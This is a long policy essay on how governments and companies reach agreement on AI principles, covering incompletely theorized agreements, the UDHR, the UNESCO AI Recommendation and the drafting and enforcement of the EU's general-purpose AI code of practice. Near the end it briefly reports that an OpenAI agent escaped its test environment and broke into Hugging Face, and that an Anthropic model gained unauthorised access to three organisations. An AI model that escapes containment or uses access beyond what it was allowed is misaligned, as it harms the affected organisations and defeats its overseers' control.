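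People who first accept a principle only to keep the peace can later come to believe in it. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom and based that right on human dignity, as known through revelation and reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*. The Catholic Church now had its own reasons to support a principle it had once resisted. But this change took about four centuries, and AI negotiators have much less time.

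In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how lawyers settle cases by agreeing on a result and the narrow reasons it requires, without settling deeper principles. If they cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. For example, three judges can agree that a city must allow a march even if one values free speech for the sake of democracy, another for truth and the third for personal autonomy.

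People can also agree on an abstract phrase and postpone the details. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives "freedom of speech" as an example. He considers agreement on such phrases crucial to writing a constitution, and agreement on particular practices crucial to living under one.

Rawls requires the parties to share a principle and believe in it, whereas Sunstein lets them agree only on a decision, each for their own reasons. Sunstein's kind of agreement is therefore easier to reach, but it gives less guidance on the next case. Bathaee (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, objects that the method is unworkable in courts that pay little attention to precedent, because a later court then has to supply the theory that the agreement left out. AI governance has hardly any precedents, so the regulator who gets the first hard case may have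 to work out principles that the drafters did not settle.

Rawls saw a related problem with his own approach, calling agreement on principles "worthless" unless people also agree on how to judge evidence. Two governments can agree that AI must be safe and still dispute every test result. This is one reason to set up a scientific panel before finishing the principles.

### Applying the idea to AI policy

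Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to a dispute between AI policy researchers who worked on harms that were already visible, such as biased algorithms, and those who worked on the dangers of far more advanced systems. They proposed that the two groups work together on particular policies without resolving the dispute. They thought this made sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

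Stix and Maas use disinformation as one example. One researcher may want to protect the next election and another may want a society that can still reason clearly in a later crisis, but both can support the same rule. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on military AI, on research that criminals could misuse, and on covert manipulation of citizens.

Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals, kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. This is a good example of success, but the treaty was, in Rawls's terms, a modus vivendi, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002, when it no longer thought the bargain served its interests.

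Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may be brittle if it skips the underlying dispute, since nobody knows which future question will break it. It may also end a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is a text full of phrases like "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without giving anyone a clear duty. To avoid this, they propose agreeing on specific actions, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

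This advice was meant for scholars with broadly similar aims. Governments and companies also have interests to defend, and some of them may want vague wording.

### Human rights, on condition that nobody asks why

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is the classic case of agreement without shared foundations. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told a story about a meeting where somebody was astonished that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They answered, "We agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why."

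Maritain thought the reasons mattered. In a speech to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reprinted in the Jacques Maritain Center's *The Range of Reason*, he said he was convinced that only his own justification for human rights was true. He knew that others were equally sure of theirs. But because UNESCO's purpose was practical, its members could agree on how to act while continuing to disagree about the reasons.

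Maritain's remark was about a discussion in one of UNESCO's national commissions, although people often repeat it as if it described the Declaration's drafters. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (Pallares Yabur, 2018) notes that his formal part in the drafting was brief.

UNESCO did try to supply the Declaration with a philosophy. In the spring of 1947 it sent a questionnaire on the foundations of human rights to between 150 and 170 people and institutions, and about 60 replied, according to The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). The UN Commission on Human Rights, which was drafting the Declaration, considered UNESCO's report that December. Most of its members apparently hadn't known about the survey, and some were angry. They voted 8 to 4 against circulating the report to member states or using it in the drafting. (UNESCO's side of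 the story, in a United Nations document, is that its staff had been in continuous contact with the UN's human rights division. Both accounts could be true if the division's staff had not told the commission.)

Some historians later treated the survey as proof that all cultures already shared the principles of human rights. Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, finds this implausible after collecting the replies and refusals. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, declined to answer because he thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. Many on the left saw human rights as an obsolete eighteenth-century idea.

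The agreement on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights came from negotiation. A committee of the General Assembly discussed the draft at 85 meetings, according to Equitas' *Happy 75th Birthday Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2024). Delegates left out a reference to God that Brazil had proposed and removed the words "by nature", which suggested a theory of natural law. Article 1 states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights" without specifying where those rights come from. In the final vote, 48 countries voted in favour, none voted against and eight abstained: six communist-bloc countries, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

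The argument about the reasons for human rights resumed when governments tried to turn the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into binding law. Western governments gave priority to civil and political rights, and the Soviet bloc to economic and social ones, so the UN adopted two separate treaties in 1966, which came into force ten years later. The United States has ratified only the treaty on civil and political rights, and China only the one on economic and social rights. An AI framework could split the same way, with rich countries accepting duties on safety and poorer ones holding out for a treaty on access to the technology.

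The Declaration was still worth having. It was not legally binding, but many countries used its wording in their constitutions, and campaigners could quote it to governments that had voted for it.

### How far AI principles converge

Hundreds of organisations have published principles for AI, and three reviews have compared them. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena examined 84 documents in 2019, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard examined 36 prominent ones in 2020, and a team led by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa published a review of 200 in 2023.

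| Share of documents that include the principle | Jobin and colleagues (84) | Fjeld and colleagues (36) | Corrêa and colleagues (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 94% | 83% |
| Fairness | 81% | 100% | 76% |
| Accountability | 71% | 97% | 67% |
| Safety or avoiding harm | 71% | 81% | 78% |
| Privacy | 56% | 97% | 69% |

The same five ideas recur across the columns, but the columns don't show a trend because each team chose its documents and drew its categories differently. No principle appeared in all 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues read, and about two thirds of the 200 documents in the largest review came from North America and Western Europe. Some of the convergence probably comes from organisations in the same countries copying one another.

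Counting documents also gives a company's web page the same weight as a government's policy. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

#### One word, two meanings

Fairness, the only principle in all 36 of the Harvard team's documents, shows how a shared word can hide a dispute. Suppose a bank uses AI to flag borrowers who will probably default. In group X, 50 of 100 borrowers will default, and in group Y, 20 of 100 will.

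One delegation thinks fairness means that a lending system makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups. Suppose it flags 80% of the people who will default and 20% of those who will repay. Group X has 50 people who will default and 50 who will repay, so the system flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly, and 80% of the people it flags will default. Group Y has 20 who will default and 80 who will repay, so it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, and only 50% of the people it flags will default.

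Another delegation objects that a flag should mean the same thing whoever receives it. For 80% of the people flagged in group Y to be defaulters, the system can wrongly flag only four people there if it still catches 16 defaulters.

| Meaning of fairness | Reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | Flagged borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | X: 20%, Y: 20% | X: 80%, Y: 50% |
| A flag means the same in both groups | X: 20%, Y: 5% | X: 80%, Y: 80% |

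Under the second meaning, a reliable borrower in group X is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group Y. Better engineering can't remove this conflict, because the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that an imperfect predictor can't satisfy both definitions when the groups' underlying rates differ. The same conflict led to a dispute in 2016 over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists compared the software's error rates by race, while the company compared what its scores meant for each race.

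Delegations that sign the same clause on fairness may understand it differently. A chair can find out before the vote by asking each delegation to judge the same dozen cases in private. If their answers differ, the drafters can choose one meaning or state in the text that each country will choose its own.

### What 193 countries accepted

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is the broadest agreement of this kind. UNESCO's member states asked for it in November 2019, and 24 experts appointed by the Director-General drafted it in 2020. After public and regional consultations, government experts negotiated the wording online in the spring and early summer of 2021. The General Conference adopted the text that November without a vote.

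Not every UN member accepted the text, because the United States, Israel and Liechtenstein were not members of UNESCO at the time. UNESCO still had 193 members, the same number as the UN, because it included the Cook Islands, Niue and Palestine, which are not UN member states.

The Recommendation has four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas. Its drafters chose not to give a single definition of AI because it would have to change over time. Their firmest sentence is that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". They also wrote that governments should not give AI systems legal personality, and that people should make the final decision when it may have irreversible effects or be a matter of life and death.

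UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence needed hedged wording to get everyone to accept it. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", though UNESCO recommendations are never binding. Governments should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule", which leaves room for unlisted exceptions. The Recommendation also does not define mass surveillance, so a government with an extensive camera network can accept the ban and call its own network ordinary policing.

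The Recommendation has had some practical use. Governments use a UNESCO questionnaire to find gaps in their laws and institutions, and by 2025 UNESCO counted more than 70 countries using it. Chile was among the first to finish, and its government then updated its AI policy and proposed an AI law. In 2024 eight companies, including Microsoft, Lenovo and Mastercard, promised to apply the Recommendation in their own work. The results of this activity are harder to measure, and a government can complete the questionnaire without giving up any of its surveillance systems.

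Governments can also fit the text into very different worldviews. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a Chinese-led body, lists the Recommendation as guidance for states. It calls for a UN-centred system to help build "a community with a shared future for humankind", a favourite phrase of the Chinese government. European officials would be more likely to defend the same text as an extension of human rights law. A joint framework is supposed to allow these different justifications, as long as the two sides would also agree on how it applies to particular cases.

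The United States rejoined UNESCO in July 2023, but two years later the Trump administration announced that the country would leave again, effective 31 December 2026. The withdrawal will not change American companies' legal duties, because the Recommendation created none, but it will put the country with the most frontier developers outside the organisation responsible for it.

#### Companies and churches

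The Rome Call for AI Ethics is closer to what Rawls had in mind, since its signatories include people whose moral views openly conflict. The Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it in February 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of several Asian religions did so in Hiroshima in 2024. Cisco also signed that year.

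The signatories of the Rome Call all accept six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. A rabbi and a software company can support these for their own reasons without endorsing each other's. But the Call is only a few pages long and has no inspections or penalties. It has never required its corporate signatories to give up something valuable that they had the power to keep, so they haven't faced Rawls's test. If the religious signatories find out that a company has broken its word, they can embarrass it.

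### From human control to a named duty

Human control of AI seems like a principle everyone could accept. To test how far that agreement goes, suppose a government uses AI to recommend whose welfare benefits to stop, and negotiators want to turn the principle into a duty.

| Step | Possible wording | Likely reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Value | People should remain in control of AI | Everyone agrees |
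| Rule | A person must approve each decision to stop someone's benefits | Most agree, though some would prefer a right of appeal afterwards |
| Test | Reviewers must catch 90% of errors that inspectors plant | Agencies and suppliers object to the cost |
| Named duty-holder | The agency must employ enough reviewers and pay compensation if they fail the test | The agency wants the developer to share the bill |

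Human control is an easy value to accept because it doesn't specify which people should be in control. A liberal may take it to mean control by the person who loses the benefits, while an authoritarian government may take it to mean control by the government.

Governments already disagree about the rule as it applies to autonomous weapons, which they have discussed under a UN convention for more than a decade. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", while US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which might allow a commander to approve a type of target instead of each strike.

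For civilian uses, parties who agree on the principle of human control usually disagree about how to test for it, because the test determines how much compliance costs. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations a day and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each case, they catch 30 of the errors, and the agency needs about ten reviewers working eight-hour days. If they spend five minutes on each case, they catch 90, but the agency needs about 104 reviewers. Both arrangements nominally put a human in control, but the cheaper one misses seven times as many errors.

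Those numbers are invented, but weak review is a real problem. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He warned that requiring oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable.

Existing texts differ in how much they specify. The recent American and Chinese statements on human control state only the value. The ILO's convention on platform work makes the platform responsible, but its phrase "appropriate human involvement" includes no test. The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use those systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It leaves most testing details to technical standards.

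If the drafters don't say who is responsible for upholding a principle, the blame tends to fall on whoever is nearest when something goes wrong. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who was alone in the car to supervise software that Uber had designed, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators faulted the driver but also criticised Uber's safety culture.

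Negotiators might do better to complete all four steps for one use of AI before they write the general principle. This follows Sunstein's advice to move to something more specific when an abstraction causes trouble. It also lets the parties argue about cost earlier, while they can still trade concessions.

### Can principles change what companies do?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued that AI developers had borrowed the approach of medical ethics without the conditions that make it work in medicine. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and owe them legal duties. They also have a long professional tradition, tested methods for applying principles to cases, and regulators who can bar them from practising. AI developers have little of this, and their employers' interests often conflict with those of the people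 their systems affect.

A small 2018 experiment supports him. Researchers gave software engineering students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas, and asked some of them to consider the code of ethics of a leading computing society. The code made no significant difference to their answers. However, reading a code once is a weak intervention, and doctors don't learn medical ethics from a single reading either.

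Mittelstadt argues persuasively against principles that stand alone, but governments and professional bodies added medicine's regulators and legal duties over time, and they could do the same for AI. Legislators and judges can build on a principle, which is a good reason to write it in words that a later law can use.

The harsher objection is that companies support principles in order to avoid laws. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had 52 members, only four of them ethicists by his count. He helped to draw up a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Members from industry and others objected to the term and to the word "non-negotiable". The guidelines that the group published in April 2019 had neither, and discussed some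 of the uses as "critical concerns". Metzinger called the process "ethics washing". (Stix was coordinating the group when she and Maas wrote their warning about vague principles, though their paper uses no inside information.)

Later events weaken his conclusion but do not refute it. Two months later the same group recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, prohibits social scoring and several other practices, and its drafters drew on the group's guidelines. In this case, nonbinding principles did not prevent binding rules and may have helped bring them about. But the Act does not apply to military uses, so it does not include the red line on autonomous weapons. And no one can show whether the EU would have legislated sooner if the group had kept Metzinger's wording.

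Companies can also drop principles they wrote themselves. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. This broke no law, and nobody outside Google had a say in the decision.

A negotiator who suspects ethics washing can ask a company whether it would support a law that uses the wording of its principles. The company may refuse in good faith, because wording that works as an aim may be too vague for a court to enforce. In that case, it should be able to propose a version that is precise enough to enforce.

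## Drafting detailed obligations with the companies in the room

Governments can ask companies to help turn a vague principle into rules precise enough to enforce. The European Union did this between September 2024 and July 2025, when developers took part in drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives few details, so the EU planned a code to explain how to carry out these duties, as Marcelin and Apraxine describe in *The European Union's AI code of practice* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show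 that its own methods meet the requirements.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani. The experts wrote every draft themselves and led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, systemic risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

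Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could attend online meetings and send written comments, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round because the code was mainly for them.

| Text | Publication | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Two weeks |
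| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Nearly four weeks, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 19 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | None |

The AI Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by ten weeks.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) set out the chairs' principles, listed open questions and gave only a partial view of the concrete rules, leaving the details for later. The chairs planned three levels: broad commitments, measures to carry them out, and performance indicators to show whether a company had done so. They also suggested conditional commitments, or "if-then" rules.

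The first draft of the EU code drew 354 submissions. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs admitted that they had been short of time and might not yet have reached some of the clauses they left unchanged. The third draft dropped the separate performance indicators and moved some of them into the main text, according to Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code*. This shortened the code but probably made compliance with it harder to check.

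Nobody voted on the text, but a developer could threaten not to sign it, and a code without the largest developers would have embarrassed the Commission. Civil society groups had to rely on comments, open letters and the press.

### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The most disputed part of the code, apart from copyright, was its list of systemic risks, because companies have to test for and reduce them.

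| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | The company must consider it, then decide whether it is systemic |
| Other threats to fundamental rights, such as privacy | Not on the main list | Optional | Optional | The company must consider them, then decide whether they are systemic |

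The first draft also listed AI that automates AI research as a systemic risk. By the third draft it was no longer a separate item, and the final code treats this ability as a possible source of other risks.

The second draft split risks into mandatory ones and "additional risks for consideration", which gave companies the option of lobbying to move a risk into the second category. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reports that Google and Microsoft both asked for this for "large-scale, illegal discrimination", using identical wording in confidential papers for EU governments. The chairs made the change in the third draft.

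The identical wording suggests that the companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association. The chairs may have moved discrimination because the companies asked, but there was also a legal argument for doing so. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate.

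The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, rejected this reading. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the Act's definition expressly includes effects on fundamental rights, and that a recital (explanatory note) mentions harmful bias and discrimination. The narrow reading would also exclude harmful manipulation, since older models could already write propaganda, yet manipulation stayed on the mandatory list.

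CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, also objected that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act. Campaigners protested in 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the chairs had made measures against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary.

Developers also disagreed among themselves about the list. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, also criticised the risks that the chairs had selected. It argued in its *EU AI Act* that companies should focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

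The critics got part of what they wanted in the final code. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then identify which are systemic. A company can no longer ignore discrimination, but it can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. The regulator may disagree with that conclusion. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentioned threats to fundamental rights alongside the four mandatory risks.

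A group that loses an argument over a code may still win it in the legislature, as the campaigners did with their complaint about intimate images. In July 2026 EU legislators amended the AI Act to ban AI systems intended to make such images or child sexual abuse material, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them without adequate safeguards.

### Outside evaluators, with two exceptions

Developers also resisted outside evaluation, though a nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that they fought much harder over copyright. The first draft had a section on "independent expert" assessments of risks and safeguards, which the second renamed "external risk assessment". The third draft required companies, with some exceptions, to obtain an independent assessment before releasing one of the most advanced models.

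The final code still requires outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. A public call lasting 20 business days is the code's example of a sufficient search. After release, companies must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

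Both exceptions are reasonable. Testing every minor update would waste the time of the few specialists, and a company can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the company is the first to judge whether an exception applies. If companies claimed exceptions for 15 of their next 20 major releases, the requirement would have little effect, so the AI Office should publish how often companies claim them.

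### Who signed and who refused

Twenty-one companies had signed the whole code by September 2026, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among them. The Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. Google signed despite concerns that the code could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

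Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's copyright and transparency requirements. It called the copyright rules an overreach and said other parts of the code would harm innovation.

Meta refused to sign any part of the code. In a confidential paper, it had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and in July 2025 it said that the final code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says Meta's top lobbyist wanted significant changes before signing, but Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, say that Meta had announced its refusal by February, months before the text was final. Either way, the third draft granted several of the companies' requests and Meta still did not sign. Before making a concession to win a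 signature, a chair should ask the company to say in writing which changes would be enough for it to sign.

### The complaint about privileged access

Google complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers, while campaigners objected that the developers had much better access. Both complaints seem accurate. A little over 30 companies were reportedly listed for the developers' workshops, and about 350 other organisations took part without access to those workshops.

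Participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they could not unmute themselves or post comments in the large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand and voted for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. The European Writers' Council could not get a full list of participants, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen to look for allies.

The chairs said they had no financial interests in the outcome and were trying to be as transparent and accessible as possible in the time they had. The Commission said the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the developers' workshops, but campaigners' sources said participants never received the promised minutes.

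Along with the third draft, the chairs announced plans for workshops with civil society and with businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). But a participant from the free-speech group Article 19 said civil society got only one workshop, where the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

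Separate meetings with developers made sense, because developers know which tests are practical and might not discuss security weaknesses in front of hundreds of people. The final stage is harder to justify. After the last public comment round closed on 30 March 2025, the chairs worked on the final code for more than three months without publishing another draft. During that time, Nemitz and Oueslati reported, the Commission gave a few leading US companies exclusive access to the latest version. Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Oueslati worked for a nonprofit that wanted a strong code, so they were well informed but not neutral.

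Euronews (2025) reported in April that the US government had also written to the Commission to object to the code. Some civil society groups, including Reporters Without Borders, had already withdrawn. Others stayed because they feared the code would be even weaker if they left.

Campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while working on the project. Insiders said the consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments. That gave them less power than the drafters, but their summaries could still affect which of several hundred submissions the drafters noticed.

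The finished code had supporters outside the industry. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, two members of the European Parliament who monitor the AI Act, called the code timely and practical.

### From signatures to enforcement

Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models and order changes. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

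Earlier in 2026, EU institutions had been pressing Anthropic for access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson could only promise to secure access, if needed, once the new powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic had already signed the code, but that alone had not given officials the access they wanted.

A week before enforcement began, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force, amending the AI Act. It delayed other parts of the Act but left the duties of general-purpose AI developers and the August date unchanged, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and removed the Commission's option to formally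 approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Mätzler concluded that the office expected developers to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

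The first hard case came from two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring.

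Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act's duties on systemic risk apply once a company places a model on the market, but OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The code's drafters could not have closed this gap, because a code can explain a legal duty but cannot extend it to models outside the law.

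Enforcement also depends on staff. In July 2026 the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission wanted to hire another 38. In November, three nonprofits and their supporters urged EU leaders to follow up the questions with evaluations and, if necessary, to issue fines or remove models from the market. They also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

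### Choices for the next drafters

A single text keeps negotiators working on the same problem. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators wrote one draft, asked Egypt and Israel to criticise it, and revised it more than 20 times in 13 days until both signed. Before the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009, governments instead combined their competing proposals into a text of about 200 pages, full of disputed passages in brackets. The summit ended without a treaty, though the text was only one of the reasons.

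The drawback of a single text is that its drafters decide which comments count. Competing drafts would let everyone see what each side wanted, but few participants could have written a full code in a few months. A compromise is to keep one main text and let any group submit alternative wording for the few clauses it cares about most. The chairs would publish each alternative with their reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

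Closed sessions are useful for discussing trade secrets and security weaknesses. The convener can still publish who attended, what they discussed and which changes they requested. If one group sees a late draft, every group should get it on the same day.

A fixed deadline stops the parties from negotiating indefinitely, but short comment periods add to the advantage of organisations with large policy teams. The EU could have kept May as its deadline and still scheduled a final public comment round by starting earlier or publishing fewer intermediate drafts.

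#### What happens if a company refuses

A company that refuses to sign a voluntary code must still prove it complies with the law another way, and the cost of doing so limits how much the code can require. Suppose that following the code would cost a company €25 million a year and proving compliance another way would cost €30 million, so the company signs. If the chairs add outside evaluations costing €10 million, following the code would cost €35 million and the company would save €5 million by refusing.

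The Commission's option to give a code general validity weakened that incentive. Nemitz and Oueslati argued that general validity would have made the code the official way to assess compliance, even for companies that had not signed. In the example, refusing would no longer have saved the company €5 million. The Digital Omnibus has removed this option, so companies will be in a stronger position when the EU revises the code. The Commission can still write common rules itself if it finds a code inadequate.

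The AI Office can also raise the cost of refusing without a new law. If it requires non-signatories to arrange equally good outside evaluations, the cost of the alternative in the example rises from €30 million to €40 million, and signing becomes cheaper again. How the Office treats Meta will therefore affect what it can ask of other companies.

Companies may also exaggerate the burden a rule would place on them. Nemitz and Oueslati recall that Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. If a company says a requirement is impossible, the chair should ask to see the calculation behind that claim.

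### Finding capture in the drafts

If one group has captured a negotiation, its influence should show when outsiders compare the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory found several changes that companies had wanted:

| Earlier draft | Third draft |
|---|---|
| Carry out "copyright due diligence" on other companies' datasets | "Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Prohibit uses of the model that infringe copyright | "Make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risks" of infringing output |
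| Treat large-scale, illegal discrimination as a systemic risk | Consider it as an optional risk |

Drafts normally become softer as the drafters learn what is practical. The softening is more suspicious if nearly all of it benefits one group, if the new wording matches that group's lobbying papers, or if the chairs give no reason for it. Other warning signs are exceptions that let regulated companies decide for themselves whether they qualify, and important changes made after the last round of public comment.

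Judging a group's influence fairly also requires looking for changes it did not want. Here, outside evaluation stayed in the code, the final version gave fundamental rights more weight than the third draft had, and Meta found the result unacceptable. The companies had a great deal of influence, particularly over copyright and discrimination, but they did not control the text.

A public log of requests would make this easier to judge. Suppose companies ask for 40 changes and get 24, while civil society groups ask for 40 and get 4. That difference would not prove capture, because some of the rejected requests might go beyond the law. But the chairs would have to explain the 36 refusals, and anyone could check whether they had applied the same standard to the companies. Without one, Corporate Europe Observatory had to rely on confidential papers and anonymous interviews.

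## Choosing an institution that can keep the agreement up to date

The EU's AI Office is responsible for the EU's code of practice. It can organise a revision, question companies and fine them for breaking the law that the code explains. No institution would be responsible for a global agreement on AI unless the parties chose one to keep it current.

Such an institution could have five jobs: assessing evidence, setting standards, verifying compliance, sharing benefits and settling disputes. No existing organisation does all five well. The ozone treaty has the best record on assessing evidence and on helping poorer countries pay. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is good at setting standards, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is good at verification. Existing institutions are all weak at settling disputes. In 2022, for example, Australia and the Netherlands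 brought a case against Russia to ICAO's council over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. The council ruled against Russia in May 2025, but Russia had already left the proceedings, and it rejected the ruling.

### Signing before the science was settled

In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data-sharing but not to any cuts, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. Two months later, three British scientists published their discovery of a hole in the ozone layer that returned every spring over Antarctica. (A handbook from the United Nations (2018) credits the early warnings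 and the hole with prompting the ozone treaties, but the convention came before the paper on the hole.)

In 1987 scientists disagreed about what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine from CFCs, and others blamed unusual winds or the solar cycle. American research aircraft were still flying into the hole from southern Chile when delegates signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the talks had left the hole aside because nobody could yet explain it. Delegates relied instead on models, which predicted that growing use of CFCs would thin the ozone layer worldwide over several decades.

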